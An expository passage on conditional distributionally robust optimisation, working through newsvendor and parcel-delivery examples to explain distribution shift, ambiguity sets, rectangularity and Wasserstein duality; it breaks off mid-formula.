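# Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimisation

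## Predictions, decisions and conditional distributions that may be wrong

Conditional distributionally robust optimisation is a method for making predictions and decisions from a model whose probabilities may be wrong. The model estimates how likely each outcome is given certain known facts, such as tomorrow's demand given the weather forecast, or the chance that a customer leaves given her purchases so far. The usual procedure treats these probabilities as correct and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss. The robust procedure considers a set of alternatives around the learned probabilities and picks the decision whose highest expected loss across that set is lowest. The method is called conditional because only the probabilities of the outcome given the known facts vary within the set, while the frequency of those facts stays fixed.

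### Ordering stock after the forecast

Suppose the owner of an ice cream shop reads the forecast every evening, which is either sun or rain, and then decides how many crates to order for the next day. The forecast is a covariate X, a variable she observes before she decides. A single value of X, such as rain, is called a context. The outcome Y is the next day's demand, which for simplicity is always either 20 or 60 crates.

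The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each pair, such as rain with 60 crates. Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y|X).$$

P(X) is the frequency of each forecast, and P(Y|X), the conditional distribution, is the distribution of demand for a given forecast. Suppose the forecast is sun on 60% of days and rain on the other 40%. Demand is high, at 60 crates, on 90% of days with a sun forecast and 20% of days with a rain forecast. The probability of a rain forecast and demand for 60 crates is then 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

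Each crate the shop is short costs £3 in lost profit, and each crate left over costs £1. The expected loss of an order is its average cost, with each level of demand weighted by its probability.

| Forecast | Share of days | Probability of high demand | Expected loss, order 20 | Expected loss, order 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.6 | 0.9 | £108 | £4 |
| Rain | 0.4 | 0.2 | £24 | £32 |

The owner should order 60 when the forecast is sun and 20 when it is rain, which costs her £12 a day on average. If she ignored the forecast, she would order 60 every day, at an average cost of £15.20. More records would not remove the extra cost. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues, 2023) reports that Ban and Rudin showed in 2019 that ignoring covariates, such as the forecast, can leave the order suboptimal however much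 data is collected.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, and its solution is a quantile. *Deep Generative Demand Learning for Newsvendor and Pricing* (2024) gives the solution as the smallest quantity that covers demand with probability at least u/(u+o), where u is the cost of being one unit short and o is the cost of having one unit too many. Here the ratio is 3/4. Twenty crates meet that threshold on rainy days, when they cover demand 80% of the time, but not on sunny days, when they cover it 10% of the time.

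A forecast of average demand is not enough, because the answer is a quantile. Average demand is 56 crates in sun and 28 in rain, and an owner who orders those amounts pays £18.88 a day, more than if she had ignored the weather forecast. *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* (2020) calls this approach "fundamentally inconsistent" for this problem. The mean is enough when the cost is linear in the outcome. Otherwise the decision depends on the whole of P(Y|X), and errors anywhere in that distribution can affect it.

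A real shop does not know these probabilities. It has N past days, each with a forecast x and a demand y. Empirical risk minimisation, the standard recipe of machine learning, looks for the decision rule π, a map from contexts to orders, with the smallest average loss ℓ on those records:

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\pi(x_i),y_i).$$

Prediction has the same form, with the predicted value as the decision and, for instance, its squared error as the loss. Sadana and colleagues point out that the method involves two approximations, since the class Π of permitted rules may not contain the best one and the records replace the true distribution. They add that the method aims for good performance averaged over contexts, so a rule can score well overall but badly in a rare context.

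The other approach is to learn P(Y|X) and then solve for the best order in each context. If the learned distribution were exact, the resulting policy would be optimal, so any avoidable loss comes from errors in the learned distribution.

### How a learned conditional distribution fails

The simplest cause of error is too little data. Suppose the owner has ten rainy days on record and estimates the probability of high demand by its share among them. Her best order in rain switches from 20 to 60 once that probability passes 0.25. If the true probability is 0.2, about 32% of possible ten-day records will contain three or more busy days, and she will then wrongly order 60. She will also be too optimistic. Averaged over all possible ten-day records, she estimates the expected loss of her chosen order at about £19, when it is really about £27. This happens because minimising the estimated loss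 favours orders whose loss the sample underestimates, an effect that decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. With a thousand rainy days, the problem almost disappears.

More data does not correct a model of the wrong form. Suppose the forecast is a temperature, and the shop models demand as a straight line in temperature with the same spread everywhere. If demand rises up to 30 degrees and then falls because people stay indoors, no straight line is correct, and a million days of records would only make the estimate of the best-fitting line more precise. Misspecification is this gap between the learned conditional distribution and the true one, which remains however much data the shop collects.

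The choice of fitting method matters a good deal. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare the traditional fit, such as maximum likelihood, with an integrated fit that tunes the model to the quality of the resulting decisions. Under misspecification, the integrated fit does better in both of the leading terms of regret, which is the excess cost over the best decision. The traditional fit can do better when the model is nearly right. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) adds a simpler method, which fits no distributional model and minimises the average cost over past outcomes. When misspecification is severe relative to the noise in the data, this method performs better than the integrated fit, and the traditional fit performs worst. A better fit reduces the harm from a wrong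 model form, but none of these methods protects the decision against the remaining error.

The world can also change after the model has learned from it. Two kinds of change correspond to the two factors of the joint distribution, as in the notation of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021):

- Covariate shift replaces P(X)P(Y|X) with Q(X)P(Y|X). Contexts occur with new frequencies, and each context still has the same distribution of outcomes.
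- Concept shift, also called concept drift, replaces P(X)P(Y|X) with P(X)Q(Y|X). The same context now has a different distribution of outcomes.

A dry summer in which the forecast is sun on 90% of days is an example of covariate shift. The shop's average cost falls to £6, but its two orders remain the best ones. Covariate shift can do more harm when the model is misspecified, because a line fitted mostly to cool days may predict badly when most days are hot.

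Concept shift often comes from an unrecorded variable. Suppose high demand on rainy days has probability 0.1 in term time and 0.6 in the school holidays, and holidays make up a fifth of the year. A model trained only on the forecast will correctly estimate the year-round probability as 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. In August, the probability is 0.6. P(Y|X) has changed even though families behave as they always did, and ordering 20 crates now has an expected loss of £72, against £16 for ordering 60. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of such shifts in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. In image recognition, shifts in X are more common because people label the same picture in the same way. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) assumes that a hidden variable makes the conditional distribution differ even among instances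 with the same covariates.

In practice the two shifts tend to occur together. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, describe a large American online retailer that predicted which new customers would leave, meaning they would not buy again within a year. The training data covered people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the firm, which had never offered more than 20% off, ran its first "buy one, get two free" promotion. The model then scored customers who joined from October 2013 onwards. The distribution of their recorded features was different, and large discounts sent by email, previously associated with a higher risk of leaving, were now associated with a lower one. The AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random leaver above a random stayer, fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural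 network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a model built from decision trees.

The drop is real, but how much each cause contributed is guesswork. Duan and colleagues infer the concept shift by comparing two fitted models, one for each period, and the two groups of customers hardly overlap in their features. Some of the apparent reversal could therefore come from fitting the models on different kinds of people. More generally, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that a finite sample does not reveal the true change in either factor, so measures of shift are exploratory and cannot establish which shift caused a loss of accuracy. Someone who wants protection against shift usually has to choose it without knowing which kind will occur.

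### The worst case over a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the single distribution in the expected loss with a set. In the general form given by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, one solves

$$\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal A}\ \mathbb E_{Q}[\ell(z,Y)],$$

where z is the decision and 𝒜 the ambiguity set, the set of distributions against which the decision must hold up. (The supremum is a maximum that the set may only approach.) The inner quantity, the largest expected loss over the set, is the worst-case risk. Most current methods centre the set on an estimate, the reference distribution, and fix its size with a single number, the radius.

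In the rainy-evening example, the model estimates the probability of high demand at 0.2, and the owner allows for an error of up to 0.1 either way. Orders of 20 and 60 crates both have a worst-case expected loss of £36 (at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 respectively). The robust order is 50 crates. The shop then loses £30 if demand is high (ten crates short) and £30 if it is low (thirty left over), so its expected loss is £30 whatever the probability. If the model's estimate is correct, this is £6 more than the expected loss from ordering 20.

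With an allowance below 0.05, she would still order 20, because the range would not reach 0.25, where her best order switches. The order jumps from 20 to 50 because the example has only two demand levels; with many levels, it would rise gradually as the allowance grew. In sun, the allowance of 0.1 leaves the order at 60, with a worst-case risk of £8.

The worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true expected loss if the true distribution lies in the ambiguity set. Otherwise, the bound can fail. In August, the true probability of high demand in rain is 0.6, well outside the allowance, and an owner who ordered 20 based on a £36 bound would face an expected loss of £72.

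The conditional version applies this minimum and maximum to P(Y|X) and holds P(X) fixed, whereas joint ambiguity sets let the joint distribution of X and Y vary.

### Measuring the gap between distributions

A radius must be measured using some distance between distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The owner's allowance was a total variation radius of 0.1, with demand confined to its two usual levels. If low demand on a sunny day counts as a failure and has a reference probability of 0.1, this radius allows a failure probability of up to 0.2. It would also allow a reference probability of 0.01 to rise to 0.11.

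The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence works with ratios of probabilities. For a distribution Q and a reference distribution P̂ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\log\frac{Q(y)}{\hat P(y)},$$

with the natural logarithm. For a failure probability of 0.1, a KL radius of 0.1 allows about 0.257, as one can check: 0.257 log(0.257/0.1) + 0.743 log(0.743/0.9) is roughly 0.243 − 0.142, or 0.10. From a reference probability of 0.01 the same radius reaches about 0.08, which is less than total variation allows from there, although from 0.1 it allowed more. The order of the arguments matters too. If the reference distribution goes first, a radius of 0.1 takes 0.1 to about 0.282. Kuhn and colleagues call that other set a likelihood ambiguity set, and a radius means little until one knows which convention is in force.

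The two distances also treat unseen outcomes differently. The KL divergence is infinite if Q gives positive probability to an outcome with probability zero under the reference, so no distribution in a KL set of finite radius gives positive probability to demand for 80 crates. A distribution in a total variation set of radius 0.1 can put a tenth of its probability on 80 crates, or on 8,000. Most authors rule this out by admitting only outcomes that are possible under the reference distribution.

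Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. Picture the two distributions as piles of sand: the distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it travels. Formally,

$$W_1(Q,\hat P)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb E_{\gamma}\,|Y-\hat Y|,$$

where γ ranges over the joint distributions of Y and Ŷ that have Q and P̂ as their marginals. Moving a probability of 0.1 from 60 crates to 20 costs 0.1 × 40 = 4 crates, so with demand confined to those two levels a radius of 4 crates raises the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.2. Without that restriction, the same budget can shift every level of demand by four crates, including to values never seen before.

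The radius here is in the units of the outcome, which makes it easier to reason about. Kuhn and colleagues bound the worst-case risk by the expected loss under the reference distribution plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. For an order of 20 in rain, the bound is £24 + 4 × £3 = £36. It is exact in this case, since raising the busy days from 60 crates to 80 uses the whole radius (0.2 × 20 = 4) and brings the expected loss to £36.

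### The mean of the worst losses

Conditional value-at-risk, also called expected shortfall, is the mean loss over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. "Conditional" here means conditional on being among those cases, not on covariates. An order of 60 on a sunny day loses £40 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The mean loss is £4 over all such days, £20 over the worst fifth and £40 over the worst tenth.

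The mean of the worst share α is itself a worst-case risk. It equals the largest expected loss over all distributions in which no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely as under the reference. With α = 0.2, the failure probability may grow fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, so the largest expected loss is half of £40, or £20. A shop that minimises its average loss over the worst fifth of days is therefore doing distributionally robust optimisation, even if it never specifies an ambiguity set. The worst-case risk under total variation can also be written in terms of this mean. With outcomes confined to those possible under the reference and a radius r, it is (1 − r) times the mean of the worst share 1 − r, plus r times the largest loss. In sun with a radius of 0.1, the two terms are £4 each, which gives the £8 found earlier.

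### From robust optimisation to conditional sets

Beale and Dantzig independently introduced optimisation of an expected loss under a known distribution in 1955. Three years later Herbert Scarf studied the ordering problem of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand, and who chooses the best order for the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues credit him with pioneering the distributionally robust approach. Robust optimisation, which began with Soyster in 1973, uses no probabilities and guards against the worst outcome in a set. Under this approach the ice cream shop would order 50 crates in every weather and lose £30 every day, which shows why critics found it too cautious. Researchers neglected it until the late 1990s.

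Early work on distributionally robust optimisation followed Scarf in defining the set of candidate distributions by moments such as means and variances. Very different distributions can have the same moments, so these sets include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. In 2013, Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed sets centred on a reference distribution, with a radius that can shrink as data accumulates. In 2018, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, among others, used Wasserstein distance to extend the idea to continuous outcomes.

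Covariates came from a separate line of work. According to Sadana and colleagues, Bertsimas and Kallus (2020) appear to have been the first to formalise the two-step procedure of learning P(Y|X) and then optimising. A known weakness of this procedure is that flexible estimates of P(Y|X) give overly optimistic decisions when there are many covariates, for much the same reason that ten rainy days misled the shop. One remedy was to put an ambiguity set around the estimate in each context, and several versions appeared within a short time. *Distributionally Robust Local Non-parametric Conditional Estimation* (2020) derives a set of conditional distributions near one chosen context from a ball of joint distributions. *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020) builds its reference distribution from the errors of a regression and lets the radius vary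 by context.

Later work has continued to change what the set may contain. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, restrict it to distributions that respect a causal structure between covariates and outcomes. The terminology is still unsettled, and *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) uses "conditional robust optimization" for any method with a context-dependent set, whether of outcomes or of distributions of outcomes.

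## The conditional worst-case objective

The conditional objective starts from the learned distribution P̂(Y|X=x) in each context x and a ball of radius r around it. For a decision rule π, one finds the largest expected loss over the ball in each context, then averages these worst cases over contexts at their usual frequencies:

$$\mathcal R_r(\pi)=\mathbb E_X\Big[\sup_{Q\in\mathcal A_r(X)}\mathbb E_{Y\sim Q}\,\ell(\pi(X),Y)\Big],\qquad \mathcal A_r(x)=\{Q:\ d(Q,\hat P(\cdot|x))\le r\}.$$

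Here d is a distance such as total variation, and the best rule minimises 𝓡ᵣ(π). *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, Yi and Wang, 2024) states this objective for classification, using a Wasserstein ball. The covariates are an item, such as an image, together with the labels that unreliable annotators gave it. The outcome is the true label, which nobody observes. The paper refers to Shapiro and Pichler's *Conditional Distributionally Robust Functionals* (2024) for the general framework.

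### Per-context and average radii

The ball above has the same radius in every context (though r could also depend on x). A looser objective limits only the average deviation. It considers whole families of conditional distributions, one distribution Qₓ for each context, and takes

$$\overline{\mathcal R}_r(\pi)=\sup_{(Q_x)}\Big\{\mathbb E_X\,\mathbb E_{Y\sim Q_X}\ell(\pi(X),Y)\ :\ \mathbb E_X\,d(Q_X,\hat P(\cdot|X))\le r\Big\}.$$

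A family that stays within r in every context also stays within r on average. For the same r, the worst-case risk is therefore never lower with an average radius than with a per-context radius, and it can be much higher.

Suppose a delivery firm carries equal numbers of two kinds of parcel, A and B. A failure is a late delivery, which costs £1 for A and £10 for B. Under the firm's model, the probability of failure is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, and the firm uses a total variation radius of 0.4.

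| | Failure probability, A | Failure probability, B | Expected cost per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.1 | 0.3 | £1.55 |
| Worst case, per-context radius 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | £3.75 |
| Worst case, average radius 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | £5.10 |

With a per-context radius, each failure probability rises by 0.4. An average radius of 0.4 over two equally common contexts instead allows a total deviation of 0.8, split between them in any way. A given rise in the failure probability costs ten times as much for B as for A, so the worst case raises B's failure probability to 1, which uses 0.7 of the total, and raises A's by the remaining 0.1. The expected cost is then 0.5 × 0.2 × £1 + 0.5 × 1 × £10 = £5.10.

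The same radius permits different deviations in the two versions. An average radius of 0.22 would already give a worst-case risk of £3.75, because the worst case would put all of the deviation in B. Rarer contexts are even more exposed, because an average radius r permits a deviation of up to r/w in a context that makes up a share w of cases, subject to the maximum total variation of 1. An average radius of 0.1 therefore allows for a model that is completely wrong in any one context that accounts for at most a tenth of cases.

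### A decision in a single context

Often the decision-maker has already observed the context, call it x₀, and has one decision z to make. Poursoltani, Delage and Georghiou (2023), in *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization*, write the problem in this form:

$$\min_{z}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(z,Y)\,|\,X=x_0].$$

The set 𝓜 usually contains joint distributions of covariates and outcomes. In *Robustifying Conditional Portfolio Decisions via Optimal Transport*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use such a set for a portfolio manager who sees some market information and then chooses the investments with the best worst-case trade-off between risk and return. This problem is harder than an ordinary worst-case problem because the conditional expectation is a ratio whose denominator, the probability of the context, can change with Q, so the objective is not linear in Q.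 Nguyen and colleagues show how to reformulate it. *Conditional Risk Minimization with Side Information* (2025) describes such proposals as fragmented, since some depend on restrictive structural assumptions and others handle only a few risk measures. It offers a common framework that contains existing methods as special cases and leads to convex problems for nearly all the major risk measures.

If the only uncertainty at x₀ is the ball 𝒜ᵣ(x₀), the single-context problem is one term of the per-context objective. If π may also be any map from contexts to decisions, a planner can minimise the per-context objective by solving a separate problem for each context, and can wait to observe the context before solving its problem. This separation is not possible when π is a neural network, because all contexts share its parameters and a change that improves the decision in one context may worsen it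 in another.

### Rectangular sets

The per-context objective places the supremum inside the expectation. Distributionally robust optimisation normally places it outside, with one worst distribution for the whole problem. To compare them, let 𝓜 contain every joint distribution that has the usual P(X) and a conditional distribution in 𝒜ᵣ(x) for every x. Under conditions discussed below,

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal M}\mathbb E_Q\,\ell(\pi(X),Y)=\mathbb E_X\Big[\sup_{Q\in\mathcal A_r(X)}\mathbb E_{Y\sim Q}\,\ell(\pi(X),Y)\Big].$$

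The left-hand side cannot exceed the right, because in each context the expected loss under any member of 𝓜 is at most the supremum over that context's ball. For the reverse inequality, we can choose a distribution in each context whose expected loss is within a small δ of the supremum. Combining these choices with P(X) gives a member of 𝓜 whose overall expected loss is within δ of the right-hand side.

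The second half of the argument requires a rectangular set, meaning one that still contains the joint distribution when conditionals from different members are combined. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) defines rectangularity as the requirement that any marginal distribution in the set can be paired with any measurable selection of conditional distributions from the sets allowed for them.

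In the parcel example, a per-context radius of 0.4 allows any combination of a failure probability between 0 and 0.5 for A and one between 0 and 0.7 for B, so the allowed pairs literally form a rectangle. The pairs allowed by an average radius do not form a rectangle, because they include a failure probability of 0.9 for A (with B unchanged) and one of 1.0 for B (with A unchanged), but not both at once. Taking the worst value for each parcel separately would therefore give an expected cost of 0.5 × £0.90 + 0.5 × £10 = £5.45, which is more than the true worst case of £5.10.

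With continuous covariates, the distribution chosen in each context must depend measurably on the context, or the combined distribution may not exist. *A Central Limit Theorem for Sets of Probability Measures* (2020) shows how rectangularity helps. If two members of the set are combined by using whichever has the higher conditional expectation in each context, the result is also a member. Repeating this step gives a sequence of members whose conditional expectations rise to the worst case.

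Pichler and Shapiro (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Distributionally Robust Multistage Optimization*, define a conditional worst case for any set 𝓜, rectangular or not. For a random loss Z, their conditional distributionally robust functional is

$$\mathcal R_{|X}(Z)=\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{Q\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb E_Q[Z\,|\,X].$$

The essential supremum is the smallest function of the context that is at least as large as each of these conditional expectations, ignoring sets of contexts with probability zero. An ordinary supremum would be ambiguous, because each conditional expectation can take arbitrary values on a set of probability zero, and the union of uncountably many such sets can have positive probability.

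Write 𝓡(Z) for the unconditional worst case, the supremum of E_Q[Z] over 𝓜. Pichler and Shapiro prove that

$$\mathcal R(Z)\le\mathcal R\big(\mathcal R_{|X}(Z)\big).$$

For each Q, the expected loss is the average of its conditional expected losses, and the conditional functional is at least as large as each of these conditional losses. With the average radius, the left-hand side is the £5.10 above and the right-hand side is the £5.45. With the per-context radius, both sides are £3.75.

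### Planning ahead and deciding on the day

The gap between £5.10 and £5.45 can lead to contradictory decisions. Suppose the firm can pay an extra 40p to send an A parcel by a guaranteed service, which removes the risk of a late delivery. No similar service exists for B parcels.

With an average radius of 0.4, a firm that plans in advance should decline the service. Averaged over all parcels, using it for every A parcel would lower the worst-case risk by 10p, from £5.10 to £5.00, but would cost 20p, since half the parcels are A and the service costs 40p for each. Now an A parcel arrives, and the firm reconsiders with the same set of distributions. The set permits a failure probability of 0.9 for A, so the worst-case cost of ordinary delivery is 90p, and the firm now prefers to pay 40p for the service. This reverses the plan, although the firm has learned only what kind of parcel it has.

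A per-context radius avoids the conflict. In advance, the service saves 25p per parcel and costs 20p, and on the day it saves 50p and costs 40p, so the firm buys it either way.

Economists call this agreement dynamic consistency, and it was the original reason for rectangularity. *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) traces rectangularity to Epstein and Schneider's 2003 work on recursive multiple priors, a theory of how someone makes decisions over time when they have a set of probability distributions and dislike not knowing which is right. Under rectangularity, the worst-case expectation satisfies a version of the law of iterated expectations, so the decision-maker can work backwards from the last decision to the first.

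Robust planning uses the same idea. A Markov decision process models repeated decisions, where taking an action in a state yields a reward and a random next state. In the robust version, the planner does not know the transition probabilities exactly and maximises the worst-case return over a set of possible probabilities. The current state corresponds to the context and the next state to the outcome. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes s-rectangular sets, which are a Cartesian product over states, from sa-rectangular sets, which are a Cartesian product over state-action pairs. Either assumption lets a planner find an optimal policy efficiently by adapting the classical fixed-point algorithms.

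### Two sources of confusion

Pichler and Shapiro use the word "rectangular" more narrowly, for sets that contain only products of marginal distributions, so in each candidate the outcome is independent of the context. The supremum and the expectation then usually cannot be exchanged. Suppose the ice cream shop orders 60 crates in sun and 20 in rain, and considers every distribution of demand on the levels 20 and 60, with the same distribution for both forecasts. The worst distribution makes high demand certain. It causes no loss in sun and a loss of £120 in rain, or £48 a day on average. If the distribution may depend on the forecast, low demand in sun adds £24 a day and the worst case is £72.

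The two values agree when the same distribution is worst in every context. Pichler and Shapiro give the example of an outcome with a known mean on a known interval, and a loss that is convex in the outcome. The worst distribution then puts all its probability on the two ends of the interval. The shop's loss is convex in demand, so this applies whatever quantity it orders. A similar ambiguity affects robust Bayesian statistics. A set can be rectangular for one order of arriving information and not for another, but according to *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, authors often call a set rectangular without specifying the order.

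The other confusion is about what it means to make a risk measure conditional. For example, the ambiguity set for conditional value-at-risk over the worst fifth of cases allows any distribution that makes no case more than five times as likely. If the cases are pairs of a forecast and a level of demand, the set includes distributions that move all the probability of busy sunny days onto rainy days, so low demand is certain whenever the forecast is sun. The conditional functional for an order of 60 is then £40, the largest possible loss, whereas the mean loss over the worst fifth of sunny days is £20. Pichler and Shapiro show that the conditional functional equals the largest possible loss in every context that is not too common (here, up to 80% of cases). Shapiro and Pichler compared the two constructions in a later paper.

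Poursoltani and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the frequency of each context and limiting how much more likely an outcome can become within that context. They show that the worst-case risk is then the average over contexts of the conditional value-at-risk, which is £20 for the sunny order. Their set is rectangular in the sense of Epstein and Schneider.

### The Wasserstein dual

The per-context objective still requires searching over distributions in every context. A dual form replaces each search with a minimisation over one number. Guo and colleagues derive the dual form using only linear programming, because a classification problem has finitely many outcomes.

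For a fixed context and decision, p̂ₖ is the reference probability of outcome k, ℓⱼ is the loss if the outcome is j, and c(j,k) is the distance between outcomes j and k. The Wasserstein distance used so far has order 1. In the version of order p, each unit of probability moved from k to j adds c(j,k) raised to the power p to a total, and the distance is the p-th root of the smallest possible total.

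Any distribution in the ball results from moving probability between outcomes. Write mⱼₖ for the amount moved from k to j, where mₖₖ is the amount left in place. The worst-case expected loss is the solution of a linear programme:

$$\max_{m\ge 0}\ \sum_{j,k}\ell_j\,m_{jk}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j m_{jk}=\hat p_k\ \text{ for every }k,\qquad \sum_{j,k}c(j,k)^p\,m_{jk}\le r^p.$$

The last constraint is a budget for moving probability. Now choose any number λ ≥ 0. A plan that meets the constraint has a non-negative amount of budget left over, so adding λ times that amount cannot reduce the expected loss:

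$$\sum_{j,k}\ell_j\,m_{jk}\ \le\ \lambda r^p+\sum_{k}\sum_j m_{jk}\big(\ell_j-\lambda c(j,k)^p\big)\ \le\ \lambda r^p+\sum_k\hat p_k\,\max_j\big\{\ell_j-\lambda c(j,k)^p\big\}.$$

The second inequality holds because the amounts that start at k add up to p̂ₖ, and the most they could contribute is what they would contribute if all of them went to the outcome with the highest loss net of moving costs. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the lowest of these bounds equals it. Averaging over contexts gives

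$$\mathcal R_r(\pi)=\mathbb E_X\Big[\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r^p+\mathbb E_{Y\sim\hat P(\cdot|X)}\max_{y'}\big(\ell(\pi(X),y')-\lambda c(y',Y)^p\big)\Big\}\Big].$$

The multiplier λ penalises moving probability. When λ is large, the maximum is attained by leaving each outcome where it is, so only the expected loss under the reference distribution and the term λrᵖ remain. When λ is small, the maximum is attained by moving outcomes to values with higher loss. Each context has its own multiplier because the infimum is inside the expectation over contexts.

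The parcels can serve as a check, because total variation is the Wasserstein distance of order 1 when any two different outcomes are one unit apart. For a parcel with failure probability q and cost of failure L, the quantity in braces is

$$0.4\lambda+qL+(1-q)\max(L-\lambda,0).$$

The minimum is £0.50 for A, at λ = 1, and £7 for B, at λ = 10. The average is £3.75, as before. With a KL ball, there is also a multiplier in each context, but an exponential of the loss replaces the maximum.

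### One multiplier for all contexts

Training a model with this dual would mean solving a small minimisation for every example. Guo and colleagues avoid that by using a single multiplier, which moves the infimum outside the expectation:

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathbb E_X\Big[\lambda r^p+\mathbb E_{Y\sim\hat P(\cdot|X)}\max_{y'}\big(\ell(\pi(X),y')-\lambda c(y',Y)^p\big)\Big].$$

The result is an upper bound on 𝓡ᵣ(π), since a price that suits all contexts together cannot do better in any one of them than that context's own best price. For the parcels, the expression to minimise is

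$$0.4\lambda+1.55+0.45\max(1-\lambda,0)+0.35\max(10-\lambda,0).$$

It falls until λ reaches 1, where it equals £5.10, and then rises slowly. The £5.10 is the worst case under the average radius.

Guo and colleagues prove that this equality always holds for order 1 on a finite sample. With an average radius, all contexts share one linear programme with a single budget constraint, and therefore a single multiplier. This multiplier is also the rate at which the worst-case risk grows with the radius. Each further 0.01 of average radius adds 10p below 0.35, where the deviation still goes to B, but only 1p at 0.4, where B already fails for certain. Guo and colleagues find the optimal multiplier for a general classification problem in much the same way, by ranking the possible increases in loss over all examples and labels and using the radius on the largest first.

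When the order p is above 1, a shared multiplier corresponds to a limit on the average of the p-th power of the distance. This limit penalises large deviations in a few contexts more heavily than a limit on the average distance does. The resulting bound therefore lies between the per-context worst case and the worst case under an average radius of the same size.

How loose the bound is depends on how much the contexts' multipliers differ. The bound is exact for the ice cream shop, with Wasserstein distance of order 1 and no upper limit on demand. An extra crate of unmet demand costs £3 whatever the forecast. If λ is below 3, the maximum is infinite, because higher demand always adds more to the loss than to the transport penalty. At λ = 3, moving demand gains nothing, so every context has a multiplier of 3. A radius of 4 crates adds £12 to the expected loss in both sun and rain, and the per-context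 and average versions both give £24 a day.

### Conditions for the dual

The same calculation shows when a Wasserstein ball is useless. Suppose the loss is squared error, the outcome is unbounded, and the ball has order 1 and radius r. Moving a probability of r/D over a large distance D stays within the ball but adds roughly (r/D) × D² = rD to the expected loss, which grows without limit as D increases. No finite multiplier can offset a loss that grows faster than the transport cost. With order 2, a probability of at most r²/D² can move that far, so the added loss stays near r².

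With continuous outcomes, the problem is also no longer a finite linear program. *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport* (Chen and Roth, 2026) reports that Blanchet and Murthy proved the duality for a broad class of transport costs, and that Gao and Kleywegt also described the worst-case distributions and the effect of a fast-growing loss. Chen and Roth consider problems with a separate constraint for each context. When there are infinitely many contexts, there are infinitely many constraints, and the multiplier becomes a function of the context.

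They separate two claims that the finite derivation merges: that the primal and dual problems have the same value, and that the supremum can move inside the expectation, so that one can find the worst y′ for each Y separately. Proving the first claim does not prove the second. The first can also fail, and Chen and Roth give an example in which it does because small changes are not enough to correct small violations of the constraints.

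### Choosing a version

The per-context radius suits decisions that must be justified case by case, such as choosing a treatment for each patient. If each context's ball contains the true conditional distribution, the worst-case risk in that context is an upper bound on the true risk, and a plan made in advance remains optimal once the context is observed. However, a fixed radius must be large enough for the context with the largest error, which makes it too cautious in the others.

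The average version is more pessimistic than the per-context one at equal radii, but it can be less pessimistic when each radius is just large enough to cover the actual error. In August, for example, the ice cream shop's model put the probability of high demand in rain 0.4 too low. If sunny days followed the model, the shop's two orders cost it £31.20 a day on average. A per-context radius would have to be 0.4 to cover the error, but that would also allow the probability of low demand in sun to rise from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives a worst-case risk of £40.80. An average radius of 0.16 would have been enough, since the error affects only the 40% of days when rain is forecast, and it gives a worst-case risk of £31.20.

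An average radius is therefore the better choice when the model is probably accurate in most contexts and badly wrong in a few that nobody can identify in advance. It also fits the evidence usually available, because held-out data can show how well a model does on average but seldom how well it does in a context that occurs only once. However, an average radius gives a weaker guarantee. In a context that makes up a twentieth of cases, an average radius of 0.16 guarantees nothing under total variation, so someone who must justify the decision in that context needs a per-context radius there.

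The single-context form doesn't require a rule for every context or knowledge of how often other contexts occur, so it is the natural choice for a one-off decision such as the portfolio manager's. It is less useful for training a model that will be used in many contexts, because each new value of x₀ requires solving a new problem.

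## Comparison with worst cases over the joint distribution

Most robust methods in machine learning use a joint set, in which the frequencies of the contexts can vary as well as the outcomes. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study the problem

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sup_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\,\ell(\pi(X),Y)\ :\ D(Q,P)\le r\Big\},$$

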